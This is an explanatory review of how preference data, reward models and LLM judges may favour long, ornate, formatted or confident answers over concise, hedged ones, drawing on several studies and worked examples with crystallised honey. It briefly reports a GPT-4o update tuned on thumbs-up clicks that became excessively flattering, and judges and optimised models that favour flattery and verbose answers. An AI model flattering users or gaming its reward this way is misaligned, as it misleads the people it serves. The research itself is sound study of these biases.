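# Do graders of AI answers prefer ornate prose to concise, cautious answers?

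## How judgements of answers become a training signal

Developers train and rank chatbots partly by comparing answers. A grader reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and developers collect thousands of these picks. The grader may be a person, a reward model (a model that imitates people's picks by giving each answer a numerical score) or an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to compare answers). Researchers have worried for some years that graders respond to style as well as content, so that long, ornate or confident answers beat short, plain or cautious ones that convey the same thing. If so, the next model learns to write that way, because training pushes it towards whatever scored well.

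Suppose someone asks whether honey that has turned solid and grainy is still safe to eat. One answer reads:

> Fear not the golden frost that has crept through your jar! Those glittering crystals are nothing more sinister than glucose, slipping quietly out of solution as the months go by, and the honey remains as wholesome as on the day the bees sealed it in the comb. Lower the jar into a bath of warm water and watch its contents loosen, little by little, into liquid amber.

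Another reads:

> I think it's fine. The crystals are probably just glucose coming out of solution, and standing the jar in warm water should make it liquid again.

Both answers say that the honey is safe, that the crystals are glucose and that warm water will melt them. The longer one is written in ornate prose, also called flowery or purple, which is heavy in imagery, modifiers or elevated vocabulary. The shorter one hedges, using "I think", "probably" and "should" to mark claims as uncertain, but it still gives a specific answer. Because the two differ in length, ornament and confidence, we can't tell from a single vote which difference decided it.

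### From a choice to a score

The usual way to train on human comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the standard steps in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A language model that can already follow instructions writes two answers to a prompt, a human rater picks one, and the developers store the prompt with the chosen and rejected answers. These records are called preference data.

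Training uses a rater's choice between two answers, but not the reasons for it and usually not its strength. Some early projects let raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers then reduced each mark to a win or loss for training (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Meta did use the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank. A rater who slightly preferred the ornate answer therefore usually counts the same as one who could not stand the plain answer. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

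A reward model turns these records into scores. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. To connect the numbers with the choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A chosen over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

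Suppose the reward model gives the ornate honey answer a score of 1.2 and the plain one 0.8. The predicted chance that a rater picks the ornate answer is e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.8), or about 3.32 / (3.32 + 2.23), which is about 60%. This prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.8 would also give 60%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. For each record they compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.51 if the rater picked the ornate answer and 0.91 if the rater picked the plain one. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset. If raters pick the ornate answer in 60 of every 100 such comparisons, the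 average loss is lowest when the ornate answer's score is higher by ln(60/40), or roughly 0.41. The fitted model therefore reproduces the raters' split, whether they preferred the ornate answer for its imagery, its accuracy or some other reason.

The formula also loses information about how raters disagree. A 60% preference for ornate answers could mean that every rater leans slightly towards them, or that six in ten love them and four in ten loathe them. The reward model ends up with the same gap in scores either way. Lambert makes the more general point that such a model, at best, compresses preferences with many dimensions into a single number.

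An LLM judge is a general language model that needs no such fitting. A developer gives it written instructions, the user's question and both answers, and asks for a verdict. These verdicts can be used to rank chatbots or to replace human raters' choices in preference data. One reason to use an LLM judge is its lower price. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) paid about 5 cents per verdict, compared with an estimated 75 cents for a human one.

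An influential prompt for judging answers, written for the chatbot test MT-Bench and reprinted by Lambert, includes instructions to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, but not to let length influence the verdict. Detailed answers are usually longer, so a judge that follows the first instruction will often seem to have broken the second.

### From a score to a changed model

In this form of reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the policy writes both honey answers in one batch. Their average score is 1.0, so a method that compares each answer's score with the batch average will make the ornate wording slightly more probable and the plain wording slightly less.

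The 60% figure reflects divided raters, but the policy gains by moving towards the higher score however narrow the lead, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. This effect is limited by a penalty that grows as the policy's output drifts from that of the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse into a single kind of high-scoring answer. The penalty is imperfect, and Lambert's list of known results of optimising too hard for a reward model's score includes verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful.

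Best-of-n selection uses the scores without changing the policy. The system generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the top one. With the two honey answers and the scores above, best-of-2 always returns the golden frost answer, although the same scores predict that four in ten raters would pick the other.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy contains an implicit reward for any answer, proportional to the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the preference data, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Any preference for ornate prose in that data then influences the policy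 without first appearing in a separate reward score that someone could inspect.

Besides hired raters and LLM judges, users and automatic checks also provide training signals. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had tuned on users' thumbs-up clicks. The model became excessively flattering, as Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training*, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. For mathematics and code, developers now rely heavily on automatic checks of whether the result is right, which don't assess the prose. Preference data has the most influence where no such check exists, including on a reply's tone, format, length and general manner.

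### Where style ends and substance begins

Substance is what an answer claims, and whether those claims are correct, relevant and sufficient for the request. Style is how the answer expresses them: its length, wording, figures of speech, formatting, tone and expressed confidence. The honey pair separates style from substance fairly well, but only because the facts are few and settled.

Length is the first feature that can be hard to separate from useful content. Suppose the ornate answer also specified how hot the water should be and how long the jar should stand in it. Those details would help a reader already at the stove, but for one who wanted a yes or no they would be verbosity, meaning length that adds no useful information. The same problem can arise even in research that tries to isolate verbosity. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it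 with a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise and an inflated version, which is clumsy but also names jogging and cycling, specifies thirty minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A grader who picked the inflated version might have liked its wordiness or might have wanted to know how long to exercise.

Verdicts from LLM judges raise the same doubt. In an example from Saito and colleagues, a judge compares two travel posts about Hawaii and picks the one it describes as more detailed, with a wider range of experiences. That choice could reflect a preference for length or sound editorial judgement.

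Cautious wording is harder still. The "I think" in the plain honey answer is unnecessary, since nobody seriously disputes that crystallised honey is edible. But if the person asking were a parent about to stir the honey into a baby's porridge, the most important sentence in either answer would be one that both leave out, a warning that honey can carry spores that cause botulism in infants under a year old. Hedges can also be informative. If a model has only a shaky basis for the dose of a medicine, "I'm not sure" accurately describes how reliable the number is, and an editor who deletes it changes what the answer claims.

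The division between style and information more or less fails in fiction and poetry. Lambert compares two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish, a request that has no correct answer in the way that a question about who is president of the United States does. Had the user asked for a description of a honey jar for a children's story, the golden frost would have been much closer to the request than the plain answer. A grader who prefers imagery there may have good or bad taste, but is still judging what the user asked for. Lambert also argues that style is bound up with information everywhere, since a retelling of familiar material can be worth a new book. That is probably right about what readers value, but it doesn't justify preferring the worse of two factual answers because its wording is more vivid.

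### Two meanings of bias

Researchers call graders biased in two different senses, and much apparent disagreement in the literature comes from mixing them.

Bias can mean sensitivity to style. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as biased if its verdict shifts systematically when the surrounding context changes, or when features irrelevant to the task change, such as tone, verbosity and formatting, while the quality of the answers stays fixed. The paper separates this from plain error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has failed at arithmetic, and calling that a bias obscures the cause.

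The definition requires an experiment in which an answer is rewritten to change one feature while keeping the substance as close to fixed as possible. In the honey example, one could remove the imagery from the ornate answer, keep its length and confidence the same, and see whether the score changes. *RATE* (2024) applies this approach to reward models, using rewritten answers to estimate the causal effect of an attribute on the score.

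The result then depends on which features count as irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues list assertiveness, a preference for confident answers over hedged ones, as a bias. Calling it a bias is fair in the honey example but doubtful in the medicine example.

In the other sense, a judge is biased when its choices differ from people's. Saito and colleagues use this sense because they are concerned with replacing human raters with a machine. For that purpose, they consider it irrelevant whether longer answers are really more helpful, provided that the machine and the humans reach the same conclusion. They also reject a comparison with fair hiring, which should ignore gender and race, because they think verbosity affects how useful an answer is and so should count in judging it. They therefore ask whether a judge's mistakes, measured against human choices, fall evenly on long and short answers, rather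 than requiring it to pick both equally often.

Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with human choices between pairs of conversations. GPT-4 disagreed with people at a rate 33 percentage points higher when they had picked the shorter text than when they had picked the longer one. For the older GPT-3.5, the difference was 43 points. The people in that dataset also leaned towards longer text, so the models' bias towards length was in addition to the human one.

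A grader can be biased in one of these senses and hardly at all in the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave models pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they used a list. The models picked the list in 89.5% of cases (a share the researchers call skew), which shows strong sensitivity to formatting. But the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs (miscalibration), because people picked the list about as often as the reward models did.

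The reverse is possible too. Suppose that people judge 100 pairs like the honey pair, equal in their facts, and the majority choose the ornate version in 80 of them. A grader with no sensitivity to style would have to choose at random, so it would disagree with the majority in about 50 pairs. A grader that always picked the ornate version would disagree in only 20, so it would score higher on agreement with people despite responding only to ornament.

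Which sense of bias matters depends on what the grader is for. A company that wants a cheap substitute for its human raters has reason to care whether the grader departs from their choices. A reader who wants a reliable answer about honey gains little from a grader that reproduces other people's fondness for phrases like "liquid amber". Bias in the sense of departing from people's choices barely applies to human raters, who can only depart from one another. To find out whether people reward ornate prose or penalise caution, researchers have to compare answers with the same substance or adjust for the differences.

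## What large records of human votes show

The largest source of evidence is votes people have already cast on ordinary chatbot answers. Nobody rewrote those answers to keep their substance the same, so a winning answer may be longer, more accurate and better laid out all at once. But there are tens of thousands of votes, enough for researchers to measure which features winning answers tend to share and how strong each tendency is.

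### From votes to measured preferences

A vote records which answer won, but not how the two answers differed. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to describe those differences. For each of 40 traits, the model marked which answer in a pair had more of the trait, or marked neither if the trait didn't separate them. In the honey pair, it would presumably mark the golden frost answer as more verbose and more confident, and the plain one as admitting more uncertainty.

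The researchers then compared these labels with the votes and combined two quantities. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator marked one answer as having more of the trait. Agreement is the share of those pairs, leaving out ties, in which the voter chose that same answer. Random voting would produce 50% agreement, so they rescale agreement to run from −1 to 1 before multiplying:

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

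A strength of 1 would mean that the two answers in every pair differ in the trait and that voters always choose the one with more of it. A strength near zero can mean that voters don't care about the trait, or that the two answers seldom differ in it.

Findeis and colleagues applied this to 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers to a prompt. The votes date from June to August 2024. The table lists the strengths for eight traits and the share of voters' choices, calculated from the paper's agreement scores.

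| Trait | Pairs in which one answer has more of it | How often voters chose that answer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| Verbosity | 96% | 58% | 0.16 |
| Factual correctness | 30% | 68% | 0.11 |
| Confidence | 43% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Conciseness | 47% | 40% | −0.09 |
| Avoidant tone | 11% | 17% | −0.07 |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | 27% | 41% | −0.05 |
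| Refusal | 7% | 13% | −0.05 |

Most of these preferences are slight. Voters chose the wordier answer about 58% of the time. Only refusals and evasive answers lost by a wide margin.

Gemini labelled one answer as more verbose in almost every pair but labelled one as more concise in fewer than half, although the two words are near opposites. Two of the paper's authors labelled 101 pairs without seeing the model's labels. When both their labels and Gemini's treated conciseness as applicable, they agreed on which answer was more concise 95% of the time. They agreed on whether it applied at all only 59% of the time. The direction of the preference against conciseness is therefore more trustworthy than its exact strength.

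### Length

The preference for wordier answers is stronger in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo. Findeis and colleagues divided the human judgements into two expert sets and two non-expert sets. The strength of the preference was 0.30 and 0.32 in the expert sets, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Experts picked the wordier answer roughly 66% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo roughly 70%.

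Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and machines may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts do. The data fit that explanation but don't test it. The gap is also small, so a developer who replaced the machine with experts would still collect preference data that favours length. Saito and colleagues found a much larger gap when they compared GPT-4's errors on long and short texts. The two findings are compatible because strength measures a grader's average leaning, and two graders with the same average can still disagree about many individual pairs.

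Raters in a third dataset, PRISM, also favoured wordier answers, with a strength of 0.26. For PRISM, an international group of paid participants talked to chatbots in late 2023, often about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100, which allows a more careful comparison than a set of unrelated votes.

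Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. They computed twelve features directly from the text of each answer, including its word count, its lists and headings, and its use of certain phrases, so these measurements don't depend on a language model's verdict. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a rating:

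rating = baseline for the conversation + sum of (weight × feature) + effect of the model that wrote the answer + effect of its position on the screen + error

The conversation baseline accounts for anything the competing answers share, such as a hard prompt or a generous rater, and the model effect accounts for some chatbots being better overall. Each weight therefore measures how a feature is associated with ratings among answers to the same prompt, with the other measured features held constant.

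Length had the largest weight of the twelve features. An answer longer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation among answers to the same prompt) received 5.56 more rating points. Relevance to the prompt came next, at 3.69 points. Lists and headings added 1.93.

Even the weight on length is modest compared with the spread of the ratings. In a typical conversation, the highest and lowest ratings were 52 points apart. Which model wrote an answer and where it appeared together explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised that to 25.6%. Chen and colleagues also used the weights from opening turns to predict which of two later answers from the same model a person would prefer. The predictions were right in 54.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

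People may prefer longer answers for what the extra words contain rather than for length itself. The median answer in PRISM had only 57 words, and 12.9% of the answers stopped mid-sentence because the models had a length limit, so another sentence may well add something the user needs. Participants' written comments also support this explanation. Chen and colleagues searched them with text-matching rules and found that 24% of people had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% had asked for shorter ones. The rules missed most requests of both kinds, so the true shares are probably higher.

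Length also carried more weight when the prompt was longer or concerned a controversial subject, as one would expect if people wanted more explanation for questions that needed it. But participants may not have known how much information they were getting. They perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, although the number of figures and names per hundred words had almost no relation to that perception. Because nobody checked the facts in these answers, we don't know whether the longer ones contained more facts in total or just looked better informed.

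PRISM therefore can't settle whether people reward length that adds nothing useful. It is also of little use for judging answers of several hundred words, because doubling a 50-word answer may add a missing explanation, while doubling a 500-word answer may only make the explanation take longer to find.

Another project tried to infer why people voted as they did. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) took 18,319 votes from an earlier release of Chatbot Arena data and asked GPT-4o why each winning answer might have won. They grouped its explanations, which cited clarity for 48% of votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%, with more than one reason for many votes. In one case, GPT-4o attributed the win to conciseness because the answer solved a programming task in a single line.

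Fifty people then looked at a sample of the pairs and chose among several possible reasons for each vote. They picked GPT-4o's suggestion more than 70% of the time. This agreement is limited evidence of the voters' actual reasons, because GPT-4o and the fifty people knew which answer had won but had not cast the original votes. They could agree on a plausible explanation that had not occurred to the voter. Still, brevity was a believable reason for roughly one vote in seven, so the average preference for longer answers has exceptions.

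### What people say they want

Before they saw any answers, PRISM's participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, helpfulness, safety and creativity. Length was not one of the options. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who cared more than others about a quality also gave more weight to the text feature meant to represent it, such as the density of figures and names for factuality. The average effect across seven qualities was 0.09 rating points, too small to distinguish from zero.

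This may be because people don't know what they value, but the measurements were also poor. A count of figures and names is a bad measure of how factual an answer seems to a reader. Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure, based on how other participants had perceived each model's answers. With this measure, people who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings, by 0.93 points on average, to models that others saw as strong in it. This result should be read with some caution, because models that seemed good in one respect usually seemed good in the others. When the researchers removed this general impression of quality, the effect remained but fell to 0.29 points.

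The relative importance that people gave to the seven qualities had no detectable connection with how much weight they gave length when they rated answers. But people who more often asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation increase in such requests. A developer who wants to know whether users like long answers would probably learn more by asking about length than by asking whether they value information.

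People also differed a lot in how much they favored longer answers. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven has a negative weight and tends to prefer the shorter answer.

### Formatting

Researchers chose the 40 traits and the twelve text features in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived features from the answers themselves. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair.

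Each feature starts as an unnamed number. To name it, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs in which the number was large and asked how the answers differed. A smaller model applied that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded any description that didn't match the feature's values. They then removed prompts with an objectively correct answer and estimated, separately for seven datasets, how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the difference in word count was held constant.

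On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. The estimate holds length constant, so the effect isn't just a preference for longer answers. It could still reflect content if the better organised answers were also more useful.

The effect was larger in Community Alignment, a dataset in which people chose among four answers written to express different values. Using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points. One model wrote all the answers, so differences in ability between models can't explain the drop. But Movva and colleagues found that people disagreed about this feature more than about any other, and they estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

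The discovered features predicted votes on Arena almost as well as a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on the same votes. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model scored 0.716. The gap was much wider on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic collected to train its early assistants, where the features scored 0.587 and the reward model scored 0.789. This suggests that a short list of describable features can account for most of what is predictable about the Arena votes, but less than half of what is predictable in HH-RLHF.

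### Confidence, caution and refusal

Arena voters seem to mildly dislike caution on average, but refusals lose much more often than answers that admit limits or uncertainty. Refusals lose about seven times in eight, and admissions about six times in ten. Both have the same strength, −0.05, because refusals are rare and admissions are four times as common.

The penalty for admitting limits or uncertainty also doesn't appear reliably outside Arena. Findeis and colleagues measured it at −0.01 in PRISM, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, and at +0.01 in MultiPref. Confident answers did better than average in all three datasets, with strengths of 0.10 in Arena and PRISM and 0.06 in MultiPref, so graders can favor confidence without equally disliking admitted uncertainty.

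The labels are less reliable here than they were for length. When the two authors labelled pairs of answers by hand, they agreed on which answer was more confident in only 67% of the cases where both thought the question applied, compared with 89% for verbosity. They did not check the label for admitting limits or uncertainty.

The confidence ratings also depended on which AI annotated the answers. Gemini rated GPT-5.1-Chat as slightly less confident than GPT-4o, with a strength of −0.12, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it as clearly more confident, at +0.44. Both annotators gave −0.85 for verbosity. Gemini also tended to label the same answers as confident, verbose, well formatted and factually correct. That may be because good answers often have all four qualities, or because Gemini treats confidence as a sign of accuracy. A strength of 0.10 for confidence could therefore partly reflect voters'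 preference for correct answers.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by counting phrases. Each standard deviation increase in language that refused a request, or reminded users they were talking to an AI, was associated with ratings 2.14 points lower. Caution phrases had a weight of 0.05, which is effectively zero. These were mostly safety advice, such as to be careful or seek professional help, and did not include wording like "I think" or "probably". PRISM's raters seem to have disliked refusals and, on average, to have been indifferent to warnings.

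Movva and colleagues found the same difference in scale. On Arena, refusing cut an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, though many of those refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question instead of answering directly lowered that chance by 14 points. That figure combines hedging with deflection, so it doesn't measure the effect of hedging alone, as in "I think it's fine."

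The subject also mattered. Among people's comments on Reddit, definitive answers without qualifications had an advantage of 8 points. In PRISM, where many prompts concerned abortion, religion or politics, answers that asserted a definite opinion instead of staying neutral had a disadvantage of 8 points, but those that declined to give any opinion on a controversial topic had a disadvantage of 14. PRISM's raters appear to have wanted replies that engaged with the question and showed some balance. An average that combined confidence about disputed moral issues with confidence about factual matters such as crystallised honey would be hard to interpret. Experiments that add hedges to an answer, or remove them from it, are better suited to measuring the effect of hedging.

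### Tone and ornament

PRISM's raters favored politeness more than Arena's voters did (a strength of 0.15 against 0.01), and also formal language (0.17 against 0.03). Casual language had a small advantage on Arena and a small disadvantage in PRISM. Movva and colleagues also found that an informal, expressive tone helped on Arena and Reddit but hurt in PRISM. A joke that suits a Reddit thread may seem out of place in a conversation about abortion, so it would be a mistake to treat either result as a general human preference about tone.

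There is much less evidence about ornate prose. The closest measure from Chen and colleagues is lexical diversity, or how varied a text's vocabulary is. Its weight on ratings was close to zero, at −0.07 points. Positive sentiment (0.19) and phrases that praised or validated the user (0.09) also had small weights. These results are evidence against a general preference for fancier or warmer language in PRISM. But lexical diversity is an imperfect measure of ornament, because a plain account of several chemicals may use many different words and an ornate passage may repeat the same few.

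None of the 40 traits in *Feedback Forensics* describes imagery or elevated vocabulary. The closest is creativity and originality, which had a strength of 0.07 on Arena, but an answer may be creative in its ideas rather than its wording. Greater emotion had a strength of only 0.02. In a side test on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, an automatic tool generated possible reasons for votes, which included a preference for more varied vocabulary among non-experts but not among experts. This is weak evidence, because the tool's full set of reasons predicted the votes no better than a language model did without them.

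A method that needs no list of traits can still find only differences that recur in the pairs of answers. The features that Movva and colleagues highlight concern formatting, refusal, directness, informality and subject matter, and none concerns figurative language. Voters may be indifferent to ornate prose, or they may rarely have seen an ornate answer beside a plain one. If they rarely saw that contrast, their votes contain little information about how they would judge ornate prose.

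## What happens when only the style of an answer is changed

Controlled rewrites aim to change one feature of an answer's style while keeping its substance as nearly fixed as possible, which removes the main uncertainty in vote records. If a grader consistently prefers the long or short version of the same answer, the rewriting must be the cause. But a rewrite usually changes more than the intended feature.

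### Rewriting an answer twice

These experiments use language models for the rewriting because the models are cheap. In *RATE*, rewriting about 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost roughly $60. But a model told to change only one thing will often correct the spelling and tidy the layout too. If GPT-4o added imagery to a sloppily typed answer about honey and also fixed the spelling, a higher score could reflect either change.

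The solution in *RATE* is to rewrite twice and leave the original out of the comparison. The model first adds imagery to the plain honey answer, then removes the imagery from the result. Both rewrites now have corrected spelling, so that change cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. If the original was ornate, the model removes the imagery first and then puts it back. The estimate is an average over many answers:

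effect of a feature = average of (score of the rewrite with the feature − score of the rewrite without it)

The researchers checked this on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. A reward model scored one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, also fixing the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across the whole set of reviews, the double rewrite, unlike the simpler methods, kept giving an effect near zero however many typos the researchers added.

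The same correction greatly changes estimates of the effect of length. One of the paper's sample answers, a set of hasty, badly punctuated notes on the advantages of solid-state drives, scored 0.134. A longer rewrite scored 0.174, and when GPT-4o shortened that rewrite, the score fell only to 0.163, so about 0.01 of the 0.040 gain disappeared. For several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers. The researchers suggest that reward models' reputation for favouring length may come mainly from poor measurement.

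That conclusion probably goes too far. The shortened answer about drives still explains that small drives suit compact devices, while the original only says that smaller sizes are available. If shortening keeps some of the added material, the two rewrites differ less in length than they should, and the method will understate the effect of length.

The proof that the double rewrite works also assumes that accidental changes are equally likely in both directions, and that they affect the score equally whether or not the answer has the feature being tested. Both assumptions are plausible for typos but less safe for ornate prose, because a model adding imagery may also add a new fact, then delete that fact when it removes the imagery in the second rewrite. The two versions would then differ in content as well as ornament.

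Some answers can't sensibly be rewritten to include the feature being tested. When GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, it asked whether the user wanted them "frustratingly square". The effect can also depend on the original answer. Adding imagery to plain instructions may hurt more than removing it from a travel description helps, so the method can estimate the effects of adding and removing a feature separately.

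### Counting picks and disagreements

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites but counted choices instead of averaging scores. Counting lets them compare reward models with LLM judges, which give a verdict and no score. Their two measures are skew and miscalibration:

skew = (pairs in which the grader picks the version with more of the feature) / (all pairs)

miscalibration = (pairs in which the grader and the human majority pick different versions) / (all pairs)

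Suppose a reward model scores plain and ornate versions of five answers, and people vote on the same pairs.

| Question | Plain score | Ornate score | Reward model picks | Most people pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is grainy honey safe? | 0.8 | 1.2 | Ornate | Ornate |
| Why is the sky blue? | 0.5 | 1.6 | Ornate | Plain |
| How long should I boil an egg? | 1.1 | 0.9 | Plain | Plain |
| What causes tides? | 0.7 | 1.0 | Ornate | Plain |
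| How do vaccines work? | 1.4 | 0.8 | Plain | Ornate |

The reward model picks the ornate version three times out of five, so its skew is 60%. The human skew is 40%. The model and the humans prefer different versions of three of the five answers, those about the sky, the tides and the vaccines, so miscalibration is also 60%, three times the 20-point gap between the two skews.

Random choices would give a miscalibration of about 50%, a baseline for the results below. Neither measure reflects how far apart the scores are. The gap of 1.1 for the sky answer counts the same as the gap of 0.3 for the tides, although the larger gap would influence a model trained with these scores much more.

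### Lists, length, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. They also tested three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To test the effects of lists, length and jargon, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o write the answers and then rewrite them. Three paid participants in the United States or United Kingdom judged each pair, and the majority vote determined which version people preferred.

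The reward models' 89.5% skew towards lists was close to the human skew, so miscalibration was low, at about 15% in one part of the paper and 12.6% in another. The average miscalibration across all five features in the experiment was 39.4%.

In this experiment, GPT-4o had instructions to make an answer longer and change nothing else. The reward models picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but the human majority picked it in only 33.7%. In ordinary votes on Chatbot Arena, people chose the wordier answer about 58% of the time, probably because longer answers there often contain more content.

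The raters often disagreed about length, though. The paper reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. For length the rate was 71.9%, which means all three raters agreed in only about 16% of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority. Raters choosing at random would all agree about 25% of the time. Many of the majorities might therefore have gone the other way with different raters, and some of the reward models' supposed errors were disagreements about pairs that people found nearly equal. The overall human preference for the shorter version is more certain, although with so few pairs the 33.7% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

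Reward models picked the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, close to an even split, while people picked it in just 20.9%. The models' choices therefore don't seem to reflect people's strong dislike of jargon. Miscalibration was above 50%, and the models' choices matched people's no better than chance. In one of the paper's examples, a remark about healthy blood pressure becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis", which few people asking a casual question would welcome.

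The training data help to explain why. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, when only one answer contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. Training on those pairs would do little to make a reward model penalise jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon stands out more when it is the main difference between two answers, whereas in ordinary data it appears alongside other differences. Some of those differences may be real advantages, since an expert's answer is likely to contain both more jargon and better information. The controlled pairs suggest that people mostly dislike jargon, but a developer who looked only at the training data would conclude that they mildly like it.

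The result for vagueness is harder to interpret. The questions were mostly about research on language technology, and the rewrites contrasted a broad answer that mentions many topics with one that covers a single topic in more depth. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and again disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, but those people were three of the paper's authors, who had designed the test. The paper's printed example uses a question about how researchers have studied a subject, for which a broad overview is a reasonable reply. The vague answer is also organized as a series of labelled points, while the specific one is in paragraphs. Since the same reward models chose lists so often, formatting may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

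The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, whereas the reward models differed most on jargon and vagueness. The LLM judges also picked the answer that flattered or agreed with the user in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people and a similar rate for the reward models. Replacing a reward model with an LLM judge may therefore replace one stylistic preference with another.

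For each pair, Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature, such as word count, with which version the grader chose. A correlation of +1 would mean that the feature predicts the choice perfectly, and a negative value means that graders tend to pick the version with less of it. The average over the five features was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. Neither correlation is strong, but on average the reward model tended to favor features that people slightly disliked.

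### When extra words lower the score

Newer reward models can penalise length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, where an answer can be lengthened without changing whether it is right. For each problem they collected a correct solution of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one of nearly 480 words. They then checked how often each reward model scored the concise and padded versions above the incorrect solution. A model unaffected by length would do so equally often for both.

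The table gives these results, along with the rank correlation between score and length for ordinary answers from RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models. The correlation would be 1 if longer answers always scored higher and 0 if scores had no tendency to rise or fall with length.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Padded correct answer beats wrong one | Score and length on ordinary answers |
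|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the two had similar lengths. Its 83.7% accuracy on padded solutions is almost no evidence that it can judge mathematics, because the longer solution in those pairs was also the correct one.

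The four newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was padded. Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 71.0%. The incorrect solution was the same in both comparisons, so padding lowered the correct solution's score below the incorrect one's on at least 14 of every 100 problems. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it did so on at least 25 of every 100.

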